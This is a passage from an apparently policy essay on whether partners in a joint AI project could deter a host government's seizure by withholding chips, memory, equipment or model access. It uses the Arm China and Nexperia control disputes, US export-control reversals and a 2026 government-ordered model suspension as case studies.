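Foreign buyers would matter less to a large AI host than they did to Iran. If Rieber's figures were daily, Iran consumed only about 3% of what it had produced before the crisis. American companies and government agencies could use much of a seized project's output themselves. Singapore, with its small home market, would be closer to Iran's position.

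Chips may fail faster than Russia has lost aircraft, but the host could keep worn chips running until they broke, because it would usually lose only some computing time when one failed, without the risk to passengers' lives that a failing aircraft can pose.

An experienced engineer from another company might learn to run the seized cluster fairly quickly, much as the Kiel pilot learned to navigate the Suez Canal. The researchers who choose the large experiments would be harder to replace. Russia has had the same difficulty with aircraft, since it can operate them far more easily than it can design and build replacements.

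The biggest difference between these industries and AI is the speed of technical change. A Suez pilot's skills were still useful two years later, and an Airbus built in 2021 can fly its route as well as it did when new, but an AI model that stays the same loses its lead within months if others keep advancing. Fast technical change also protected companies' bargaining power in Kobrin's data, and control disputes at chip companies test that effect more directly than canals or airliners do. The three seizures therefore probably understate how much a cut-off would hurt a host that wants to lead the field, but they are a better guide for a host that mainly wants to keep running the models it has.

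## Control disputes at two chip companies: Arm China and Nexperia

Arm China and Nexperia both went through long disputes over who controlled them. At Arm China, which licenses processor designs, a manager stayed in charge for almost two years after the board voted to remove him. At Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, the European head office and the Chinese factory fell out in October 2025 and stopped supplying each other normally. In both cases, the people who kept control of a business in China still needed something from Europe, though neither case is a clear example of a host government seizing a joint project.

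### How Allen Wu kept control of Arm China

Arm is a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies. In 2018 it sold 51% of its Chinese business to a group of mostly Chinese investors for $775 million and kept 49%. The new joint venture, Arm China, received the exclusive right to license Arm's designs to Chinese customers and could also develop its own designs.

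In June 2020 Arm China's board voted 7 to 1 to dismiss its chairman and chief executive, Allen Wu. Arm and the leading Chinese investor, Hopu, said he had failed to disclose conflicts of interest. Wu refused to leave, and Arm China announced that he was still in charge.

Wu could do this because he held the company seal and was the venture's registered legal representative. In China, a company's seal on a document generally binds the company, so banks and government offices usually look for the seal rather than checking how the board voted. To register a new legal representative, the board would normally have needed an application stamped with the seal, and Wu would not hand the seal over. He kept running the business, dismissed managers who sided with the board, and reportedly hired guards to keep the board's representatives out of the offices.

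A local government can help whoever holds a site by not acting. Wu was a company manager, and there is no public sign that any Chinese authority told him to defy the board, but the authorities in Shenzhen, where the venture was registered, left his registration in place for nearly two years.

### What Arm could have withheld

Arm China needed new processor designs from Arm and continued permission to license them. It had a few products of its own, including an AI processor and a small core for simple devices, but these could not have replaced the designs its phone and server customers wanted.

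Arm seems to have made little use of this leverage. It said it was still supporting Chinese customers, and in July 2020 it accused Wu of hindering this. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in August 2021 that Arm had stopped giving the venture its newest designs. Two months later, Alibaba announced a server processor based on Arm's latest architecture, which Arm had introduced only that March. So even if Arm kept some designs from the venture's engineers, at least one large Chinese customer was still getting new ones.

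When Arm prepared to go public in 2023, it reported that 24% of its revenue in the previous financial year had come through Arm China. Arm could not have stopped all licensing in China without losing much of that revenue and cutting off its customers there.

The dispute ended in late April 2022, when the Shenzhen authorities registered a new legal representative, Liu Renchen, whom the board had chosen as co-chief executive. Wu called the change illegal and some employees protested, but he no longer held the registration that had kept him in charge. SoftBank, Arm's Japanese owner, had wanted the dispute settled because it was preparing to list Arm on the stock market after its plan to sell the company to Nvidia collapsed in February.

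The Arm China dispute provides little evidence about what cutting off supply can achieve, because Arm never tried a full cut-off. It shows that a supplier may keep serving a business that has defied it when that business brings in a lot of money. The remedy that finally worked for Arm required a government office to change an entry in a register. Partners in a joint AI project could not count on this remedy, because after a seizure that office would be part of the government that had seized the project.

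### Nexperia's wafers and packaging

Nexperia makes more than 110 billion transistors, diodes and similar components a year, and they go into nearly every electronic product. Chinese investors bought it from its Dutch parent company, NXP, in 2017, as the Dutch economy minister Karremans recounts in *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (2025), a timeline for parliament. The Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in December 2019.

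Nexperia makes its chips in two stages. Factories, mainly in Germany and the UK, make the wafers, which are silicon discs that each carry many unfinished chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut up the wafers and package and test the chips. Karremans, the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs, explains in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that neither stage can operate without the other.

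About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from its packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to the head of the company's Chinese unit, cited in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

### The Dutch intervention

In September 2025, the ministry received reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech, was moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled. He also planned to close or shrink the European factories and laboratories once enough had moved. Wingtech had been on a US export blacklist since December 2024, and the US government was about to extend the restrictions to subsidiaries like Nexperia. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* later noted indications that the threat of sanctions had led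 Zhang to change the company's strategy.

On 30 September, Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act that let him block decisions harmful to Nexperia's production or know-how. The ministry says the order did not give it control of the company and that normal production and exports had to continue. The next day, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the section of the Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to investigate. By 7 October the court had suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of the shares under an administrator.

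Wingtech calls its treatment expropriation. The court replies that Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares and has only lost its voting majority while the case lasts. But losing the votes has most of the effect of a seizure for an owner who wants to decide where the factories go.

Karremans presented the order as a way to preserve mutual dependence. As long as Europe made the wafers and China packaged most of them, each had a reason to keep supplying the other. If wafer production had moved to China, European industry would still have needed the chips but would have had nothing to withhold in return. A partner in a joint AI project could similarly lose its leverage without any seizure if the host gradually moved the partner's part of the work to its own territory.

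### China's export restriction and the car makers

China responded on 4 October by requiring a permit for any delivery from Nexperia's Chinese sites to customers. Permits were slow and uncertain. The plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept working, but they could not replace the supply from Dongguan.

Car makers soon ran short of these components. A modern car contains large numbers of them, many costing only a few cents, and a manufacturer cannot quickly approve a substitute for one used in a braking or steering system. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico on 28 October, 24 days after the restriction began. In November it estimated that the shortage would cut its operating profit for the year by about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion.

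Honda owned neither half of Nexperia and could not settle the dispute, but the harm to companies like Honda pushed governments to act. On 1 November the White House announced that the US and China had discussed restoring Nexperia's chip deliveries, and China began to grant exemptions. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a constructive response to Chinese goodwill.

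China's leverage therefore won a quick concession, but it did not win back control of Nexperia, which Wingtech wanted most. Karremans still required Nexperia to report any transfer of equipment or know-how between its sites, and the court kept Zhang suspended and the shares under administration. China could press the minister to change his policy more easily than it could press an independent court. A US president who had seized an AI project might face similar pressure from partners and American companies, but no court order like the Dutch one would block the project's return.

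The dependence on Dongguan had not stopped the Netherlands from acting. The ministry told Beijing about the order the day it was issued and had written it so that exports would continue, so the ministry may not have expected such a severe response. Iran's lawmakers seem to have made a similar misjudgement when they nationalised the oil industry in 1951.

### The halt of wafer deliveries

On 26 October Nexperia's head office stopped sending wafers to its plant in Dongguan. In a letter to customers, which Reuters saw and Malay Mail (2025) reported, the interim chief executive blamed the halt on the plant managers' failure to pay. The Chinese unit denied this and said head office owed it 1 billion yuan ($137 million), according to Caixin Global's *Nexperia halts wafer supply to Chinese unit amid deepening spat* (2025).

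The Nexperia dispute also involved company seals. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), published on 5 November, head office accused its Chinese managers of taking the seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them. It also said it could no longer guarantee the quality or authenticity of chips made in Dongguan since 13 October. That warning also threatened the Chinese unit, because car makers might refuse chips that Nexperia would not guarantee.

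China's restriction on finished chips affected customers within weeks, but stocks at the Dongguan plant delayed the effect of the European halt on wafers. Head office had kept delivering wafers for most of October, while China's restriction was holding back finished chips. On 14 November, Nexperia estimated that the plant had enough wafers and finished chips for several months. China Daily reported that the Chinese unit had promised deliveries "through the end of the year and beyond".

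Head office also tried to get around its own cut-off by selling wafers directly to customers, who could then have them packaged elsewhere.

Shortages continued after the two governments relented. Honda suspended work at factories in Japan and China for several days around the New Year. Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers* attributes those stoppages to the Chinese export restriction, but they came weeks after the exemptions began. By then the breakdown between the two halves of the company was probably a large part of the cause. Vimal (2026) reports in *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe, keeps interim controls in place* that there was no sign of a new shortage in February 2026.

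### How the Chinese unit replaced European wafers

The Chinese unit started looking for wafers from other sources in the last quarter of 2025. A December letter to its distributors named three Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. One was WingSkySemi, a Shanghai factory with a stated capacity of 30,000 wafers a month. Zhang controlled it, and it had worked with Nexperia before the dispute.

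On 9 March 2026, Nexperia's China unit said it had begun making several types of simple chips on 12-inch wafers (The Business Times, *Nexperia China says it has begun producing its own chips*). Nexperia cannot make wafers of that size in Europe. Tom's Hardware describes the output at that stage as small batches.

In August the unit announced that it had complete supply chains within China for logic chips and for MOSFETs, a common transistor used as a switch. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) repeats the unit's figure of 330 days for the rebuilding. That count seems to start around the Dutch order of 30 September. The rebuilding took about ten months from the wafer halt.

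The unit made these claims itself at a product launch, and a complete supply chain can still produce very few chips. Its delivery figures suggest that output fell far below normal in the first months. Tom's Hardware reported in March that the unit claimed to have delivered more than 11 billion chips since mid-October. If Dongguan accounted for 70% of Nexperia's 110 billion products a year, it would normally have shipped 11 billion in about seven weeks. If the count ran until early March, the plant was working at little more than a third of its usual rate, or at a higher rate if the count ended earlier.

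The European side needed substitutes too. In November 2025, Nexperia promised to expand its other plants in phases during 2026. A year later, it was still adding capacity, both in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

Europe kept its factories, which was the most urgent aim of the Dutch order. But the mutual dependence that Karremans wanted to preserve has weakened, because each half of the company has spent a year learning to operate without the other. The order may have contributed to this, though the Chinese half might have become independent anyway, since Zhang was reportedly already moving production.

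### Two courts and a divided company

The Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation on 11 February 2026 and kept its earlier measures in force. It found that the rift since October had severely disrupted production and put deliveries at risk.

The Chinese unit stayed outside head office's control. In March, it accused head office of disabling its employees' office IT accounts, and China's commerce ministry warned of new supply disruptions, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026). Nexperia said it was protecting its network because the Chinese managers had been setting up separate systems, and that manufacturing was not affected.

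Wingtech turned to Chinese courts. In August a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan, or about $1.12 billion, in damages (Zhang, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). On 2 November the Dongguan court barred the defendants in a related case from selling shares in Nexperia or disposing of certain intellectual property.

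Nexperia announced its own lawsuit the next day. It accuses Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese units of building a rival supply chain that competes unfairly, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) adds that a Dutch court has granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU. Even if the Chinese unit can make substitutes, it could therefore have trouble selling them in Europe.

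On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says most breaches carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. It also says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, as reported in Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

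The officials appointed by the Dutch court are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and accept a minority share in the rest. The officials deny trying to divide the company, but say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, which have in effect already separated. Công Luận's *Trung Quốc kêu gọi Hà Lan bảo đảm ổn định* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister discussed relations with Chinese leaders in Beijing on 25 November and that the lawsuits were continuing in both countries.

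After more than a year, each side still holds roughly the assets on its own territory. The Amsterdam court can decide who votes Nexperia's shares but has not been able to make the managers in Dongguan obey. The Dongguan court can freeze Chinese subsidiaries but cannot give Wingtech the German factory. A joint AI project would probably divide along similar lines if it broke up, so the location of its data centres and copies of its weights would matter more than the voting rights in its founding agreement.

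### Where mature chips differ from frontier AI

Each half of Nexperia was missing an entire stage of production. Once its stocks ran out, the Dongguan plant would have had nothing to package. A seized AI data centre, by contrast, could keep running its models and would lack only what it needed to expand and improve. MacAskill's proposal to divide the encrypted weights among the founders would create a dependence closer to Nexperia's, because no founder could run the model without the others.

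Arm China's position was closer to that of a seized AI project. It had staff, customers and existing designs, but it needed Arm for the next design. Arm largely kept supplying customers, so nobody found out how long the venture could have lasted without new designs.

Third parties would suffer in an AI dispute too, but how soon depends on what the partners cut off. Chip buyers in many countries would probably notice a halt in shipments of high-bandwidth memory within months, but might not notice a halt in shipments of lithography machines for years. China could hurt car makers in 24 days because it restricted parts that were ready to go into cars.

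The greatest difference is how hard the missing input is to replace. In his letter, Karremans contrasts Nexperia's chips with those for AI and smartphones, which need the most advanced manufacturing processes. Several Chinese factories could already make wafers for simple transistors, and Zhang controlled one of them. A host that lost access to TSMC's most advanced production would have far fewer alternative suppliers.

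A replacement diode also only has to be as good as the old one. If the Chinese unit matches a part that Nexperia designed in 2015, a car maker can use the new part for the same job in 2026. A host replacing frontier accelerators would be trying to catch up with suppliers that kept improving their chips while it built its own factories.

Suppose a host could nevertheless replace its partners' chips in ten months, as the Chinese unit says it did with wafers. In the earlier example, a host without new chips fell about seven months behind the frontier each year, so it would be about six months behind when the replacements arrived. If these were as good and as plentiful as the chips it had lost, it would fall no further behind. That lag would not deter the patient host with 52% of the benefits. The threat to withhold chips therefore works only if replacing them takes years, as it probably would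 for the most advanced accelerators but did not for Nexperia's transistors.

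## Whether the partners would and could cut off supply

Withholding supplies deters a seizure only if the host expects it beforehand. In the break-even example, the patient host with 52% of the benefits would be deterred only if it thought a cut-off was at least 48% likely, or 60% likely if the seized project would decay at a rate of 0.40 a year. Partners would struggle to make a cut-off seem that likely, partly because their governments own very little of what they would threaten to withhold.

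### Companies own the inputs

ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung would probably go on selling to the US after a seizure, to keep their customers, unless their governments stopped them. A government can stop sales by requiring an export licence and refusing to grant it. Companies tend to obey such orders at once. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two AI models within hours of an order from the US Commerce Department, although it thought the order was wrong.

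An embargo would cost TSMC and SK Hynix, the suppliers that could hurt the US soonest, far more than it would cost ASML. In 2024, American customers accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales, or roughly €4.5 billion. TSMC earned about 70% of its revenue of some $90 billion from customers in North America, and SK Hynix made over 60% of its sales in the US. The partners could afford to promise ASML compensation, but covering TSMC's losses could cost more than $60 billion a year unless the embargo was limited to AI accelerators.

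### Holding several suppliers together

One government acting alone might not be enough, because the US could partly replace most single suppliers. Suppose a cut-off works only if three suppliers all join, and each decides independently. Each must then be about 84% likely to join for the cut-off to have more than a 60% chance of working. If any one of them could make it work alone, about 26% each would be enough. In practice the governments would watch each other, so an early refusal could make the others give up. But the example shows why one input the host cannot replace is a stronger check than many replaceable ones.

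A supplier that breaks the boycott can also make money from it by charging the buyer higher prices. A boycott of a seller can likewise benefit its competitors. When British and American companies refused to buy Iran's oil in the 1950s, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia profited by selling more of their own.

The US had trouble coordinating chip controls even with governments that broadly agreed with it. The Dutch government had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. When the US tightened its own rules in October 2022, Chinese chipmakers could still buy ASML's older machines and a lot of Japanese equipment. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands for the more advanced of ASML's older machines in September, eleven months after the American rules. China's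 share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. ASML said it was largely filling old orders because other customers had postponed theirs, but Chinese companies also had good reason to buy before the new controls took effect.

In that campaign, the US persuaded the other governments to take part. It could also threaten to regulate Dutch and Japanese machines directly, since many of them contain American technology. If the US seized an AI project, it would be the target of an embargo of the kind it usually organises, and nobody else has comparable means of making reluctant governments comply.

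### Punishing a host that already has the project

The partners would be deciding whether to cut off supplies after they had already lost the project, and cutting them off wouldn't bring it back. They would have little reputation to protect, so they would act mainly out of fear of what the host might do with the project. A clever host would try to calm that fear, perhaps by offering each partner cheap access to the models and its old share of the profits, and some partners would probably accept.

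American policy on selling chips to China shows how quickly a government can relax an expensive restriction. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. The US reversed this policy in July, during trade talks in which China was holding back rare earth magnets, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell the H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

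The US regards China as its main rival, yet in eight months it went from blocking the sale of a weak chip to China to approving a strong one. In November 2025 it also suspended, for a year, the rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries such as Nexperia, after China agreed to suspend new controls on rare earths. Like China, an American host would have something to withhold in return if its partners cut off supply.

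The reversal came partly from weak resolve, but some officials also argued that Chinese developers who keep buying American chips remain dependent on them. After a seizure, partners could likewise decide to keep supplying the host, reasoning that a cut-off would push it to develop substitutes and would use up their leverage.

### Stockpiles and the choice of moment

The host chooses the day of the seizure, and could wait until a large delivery had arrived. Suppose that stored chips keep the seized project at its full value for T years, and that it then decays at the rate δ. With the host's share s and discount rate r, seizure pays if

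(1 − e^(−rT)) / r + e^(−rT) / (r + δ) > s / r

With a share of 52% and a decay rate of 0.40, the patient host, with r = 0.10, would need a stock lasting more than five years. A president who acts as if r were 0.35, because of a 25% yearly chance of leaving office, would need less than four months' worth.

If the project's computing capacity has to grow 3.3-fold a year to keep up with the world's, the president's four-month stock of chips would have to equal about 43% of the project's installed capacity. The patient host's stock would have to be more than 400 times the installed capacity, which nobody could buy, let alone hide. Stockpiling is therefore mainly a danger with a host that was already close to seizing the project.

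A host could also wait to seize the project until its partners had other worries. A crisis in the Taiwan Strait, for example, would be a bad time for Japan or South Korea to start an embargo against the US.

### What the US could threaten in return

American companies supply the industries that the partners would use against the US. ASML makes much of the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. If the US answered a Dutch embargo by stopping those shipments, ASML could not complete new EUV machines for any customer. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix depend on factory equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most of the chips they make are designed with American software.

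The two Korean companies also need American permission to bring equipment into their factories in China. In 2025 the US withdrew their open-ended permission and then approved shipments for 2026 only. A Korean government considering an embargo on memory chips would know that the next approval was less than a year away.

The partners also depend on the US for their defence. The US has treaties to defend the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and keeps tens of thousands of troops in both Japan and South Korea. Taiwan has no such treaty and relies on American weapons and the hope of American help. A president could raise doubts about these commitments without openly threatening anyone. But the US would be taking a risk too, since China might act on those doubts and capture the factories that make the US's chips.

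### The model cut-off of June 2026

An American host could also cut off its partners' access to AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

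The order covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. The government's full reasons remain disputed. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source account that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

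Allied countries got no exemption at first. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick wrote again on 26 June to exempt "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The organisations approved at that stage were all American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other users in the US and abroad.

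In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the US government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. It also promised officials earlier access for testing.

The case is strong evidence that the US can cut off its allies within hours. The Commerce Department acted without clear legal authority. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. One customer sued, but Anthropic had complied before any court could rule. The case is weaker evidence about whether the US would use such a cut-off to punish allies, because officials were responding to a security concern and reversed the order in under three weeks.

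Partners in a joint project would be more exposed to a cut-off than Anthropic's customers were, because those customers could turn to other companies' models, whereas MacAskill's plan would ask members to stop their own frontier training. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. A partner that relied on remote access could lose its AI on the day it announced an embargo, while one with a usable copy of the weights and its own data centre could keep working.

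### A Gulf host running American chips

The balance would be very different if the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hosted the project. In May 2025 Trump and the country's president announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. News agencies reported preliminary terms under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the US at least as large as those in the UAE.

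The US then approved the chips one licence at a time. The first approvals reportedly came in October 2025, after the UAE had made plans for matching investments in the US, and covered only projects run by American companies. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. That is about a third of G42's yearly share under the preliminary terms. In August 2026, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* still treated the planned Gulf data centres as projects that might not go ahead.

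The UAE has some leverage. Its state funds invest in American AI companies, which need the money. Brookings also warns that countries hosting much American AI infrastructure could put pressure on the US in a dispute, because moving data centres is slow and expensive. But a host can apply this pressure only while American companies still use the data centres. A seizure would drive them out and leave the UAE with machines it could not replace.

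A Gulf government that seized a project from the US would also have to defend those machines. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. After a seizure, the government could not be sure of American help against the next attack. It might turn to China, which had close business ties with G42 before G42 moved towards American partners, but China is short of advanced chips itself.

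In this case the US government could stop the flow of new chips by itself, so the partners would not need to keep a group of suppliers united. But the other members would still depend on its willingness to act, and a US administration that wanted Emirati investment might prefer to make a deal.

### Committing in advance

Partners could write the punishment for a seizure into law before the project begins. Each would require its licensing office to refuse exports to the host once an agreed body found that a seizure had occurred, and a common fund would compensate the exporters. Forethought proposes barring AI-related trade with countries that refuse to stop frontier training, and a treaty could extend that penalty to a member that seizes the project. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, the AI researcher Paul Röttger proposes securing Europe's access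 to American models in a similar way, through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

But a later government can abandon such commitments. In January 2025 the US issued a detailed rule on AI exports. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) explains that the rule favoured 18 allies and gave most other countries quotas of computing power. The next administration dropped it in May, before its main obligations had begun. WilmerHale reports that officials promised a replacement, but according to Woodward and Rogoyski none followed.

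A commitment to stop supplies could also put the US off joining. Forethought lists a secure supply of chips among the project's attractions for the US, including promises from the other countries to deliver a certain number. The founding treaty would have to both guarantee deliveries and set out when the partners must stop them.

### Automatic suspension

A treaty could make suspension the default, so that deliveries stop unless the partners vote to continue them. The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement had such a rule. If a participant complained of a serious breach, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so any permanent member could bring them back with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them and the rule could not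 make them take part.

Someone must still decide whether a seizure has happened. Police entering a data centre would be a clear sign, but a host might delay inspections, replace a few foreign managers or reserve chips for its army in an emergency. If the rule for cutting off supply sets a high threshold, the host can take over gradually without reaching it. With a low threshold, partners might stop deliveries to a host that had done nothing wrong, as the US cut off a model in June 2026 over a flaw that its developer considered minor. Partners might also misuse the rule to demand a larger share of the profits.

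A host that fears an unfair cut-off will prepare for one, and the same preparations would help it survive a cut-off after a seizure. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the US, because the US kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal. The June cut-off had a similar effect on opinion. Within days, G7 leaders were discussing a "trusted partners" arrangement to get round the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). CEPA argues that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers.

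An independent panel could review each suspension within a few weeks and order compensation if the suspension was unjustified. Continuing deliveries during the review would protect an honest host from loss, but it would also give a dishonest host a number of extra chips that depends on the size of each delivery.

### Small deliveries

If the project's capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a yearly delivery would have to equal 2.3 times the capacity already running, ignoring chips that fail. A quarterly delivery would equal about 35% of existing capacity, and a monthly one about 10%. With monthly deliveries, the host would gain little by waiting for a shipment before seizing the project, and the partners would miss only one delivery during a one-month review.

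The same thin supply would leave an innocent host with little to fall back on if its partners stopped deliveries by mistake. The partners could keep a reserve in a neutral country and let the panel release it, but idle chips are expensive and lose value quickly. A large training run also needs most of its chips at the same time, so a thin supply is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's wish for much larger runs fairly soon.

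Small deliveries would do even less to restrain a host that could get chips elsewhere. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that users will get round any single point of control, and recommends limiting both chips and access to models. A Gulf host would find both limits hard to avoid, and the UAE has already accepted chips under separate licences because it had no comparable supplier. The US would have less reason to accept such terms from the Netherlands or South Korea, since its own companies design the chips and operate the largest numbers of them.
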